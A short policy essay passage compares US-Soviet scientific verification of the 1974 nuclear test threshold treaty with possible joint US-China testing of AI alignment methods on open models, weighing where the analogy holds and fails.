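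In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they could not agree on how to measure the size of an explosion. The Americans came to favour a cable buried near the bomb, which would show how fast the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviets preferred distant seismometers. In 1986 a private American group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, arranged with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put seismometers near the main Soviet test site. Two years later the governments let each other's scientists measure one explosion in Nevada and one in Kazakhstan, using both methods. The governments agreed on detailed inspection rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December.

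The scientists could do this without revealing how to build a better bomb. They tried rival methods on the same explosions, much as institutes could try alignment methods on the same downloadable model. Private scientists had also set up equipment on the other side's territory before the governments agreed to do anything similar, which is encouraging for the International Dialogues.

But the size of an explosion is a physical quantity, and measuring a bomb does not change how it behaves. No existing instrument shows whether an AI system has the right goal. The two governments also owned the weapons, whereas Washington and Beijing would need companies to cooperate or have to compel them. Finally, the measurements supported a limit that both sides had already signed, and no such limit exists for AI.

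The slow pace is another problem. Fourteen years passed between the treaty and the joint experiment. AI researchers would have to move much faster, though with open models they would not have to wait for either government to share anything.
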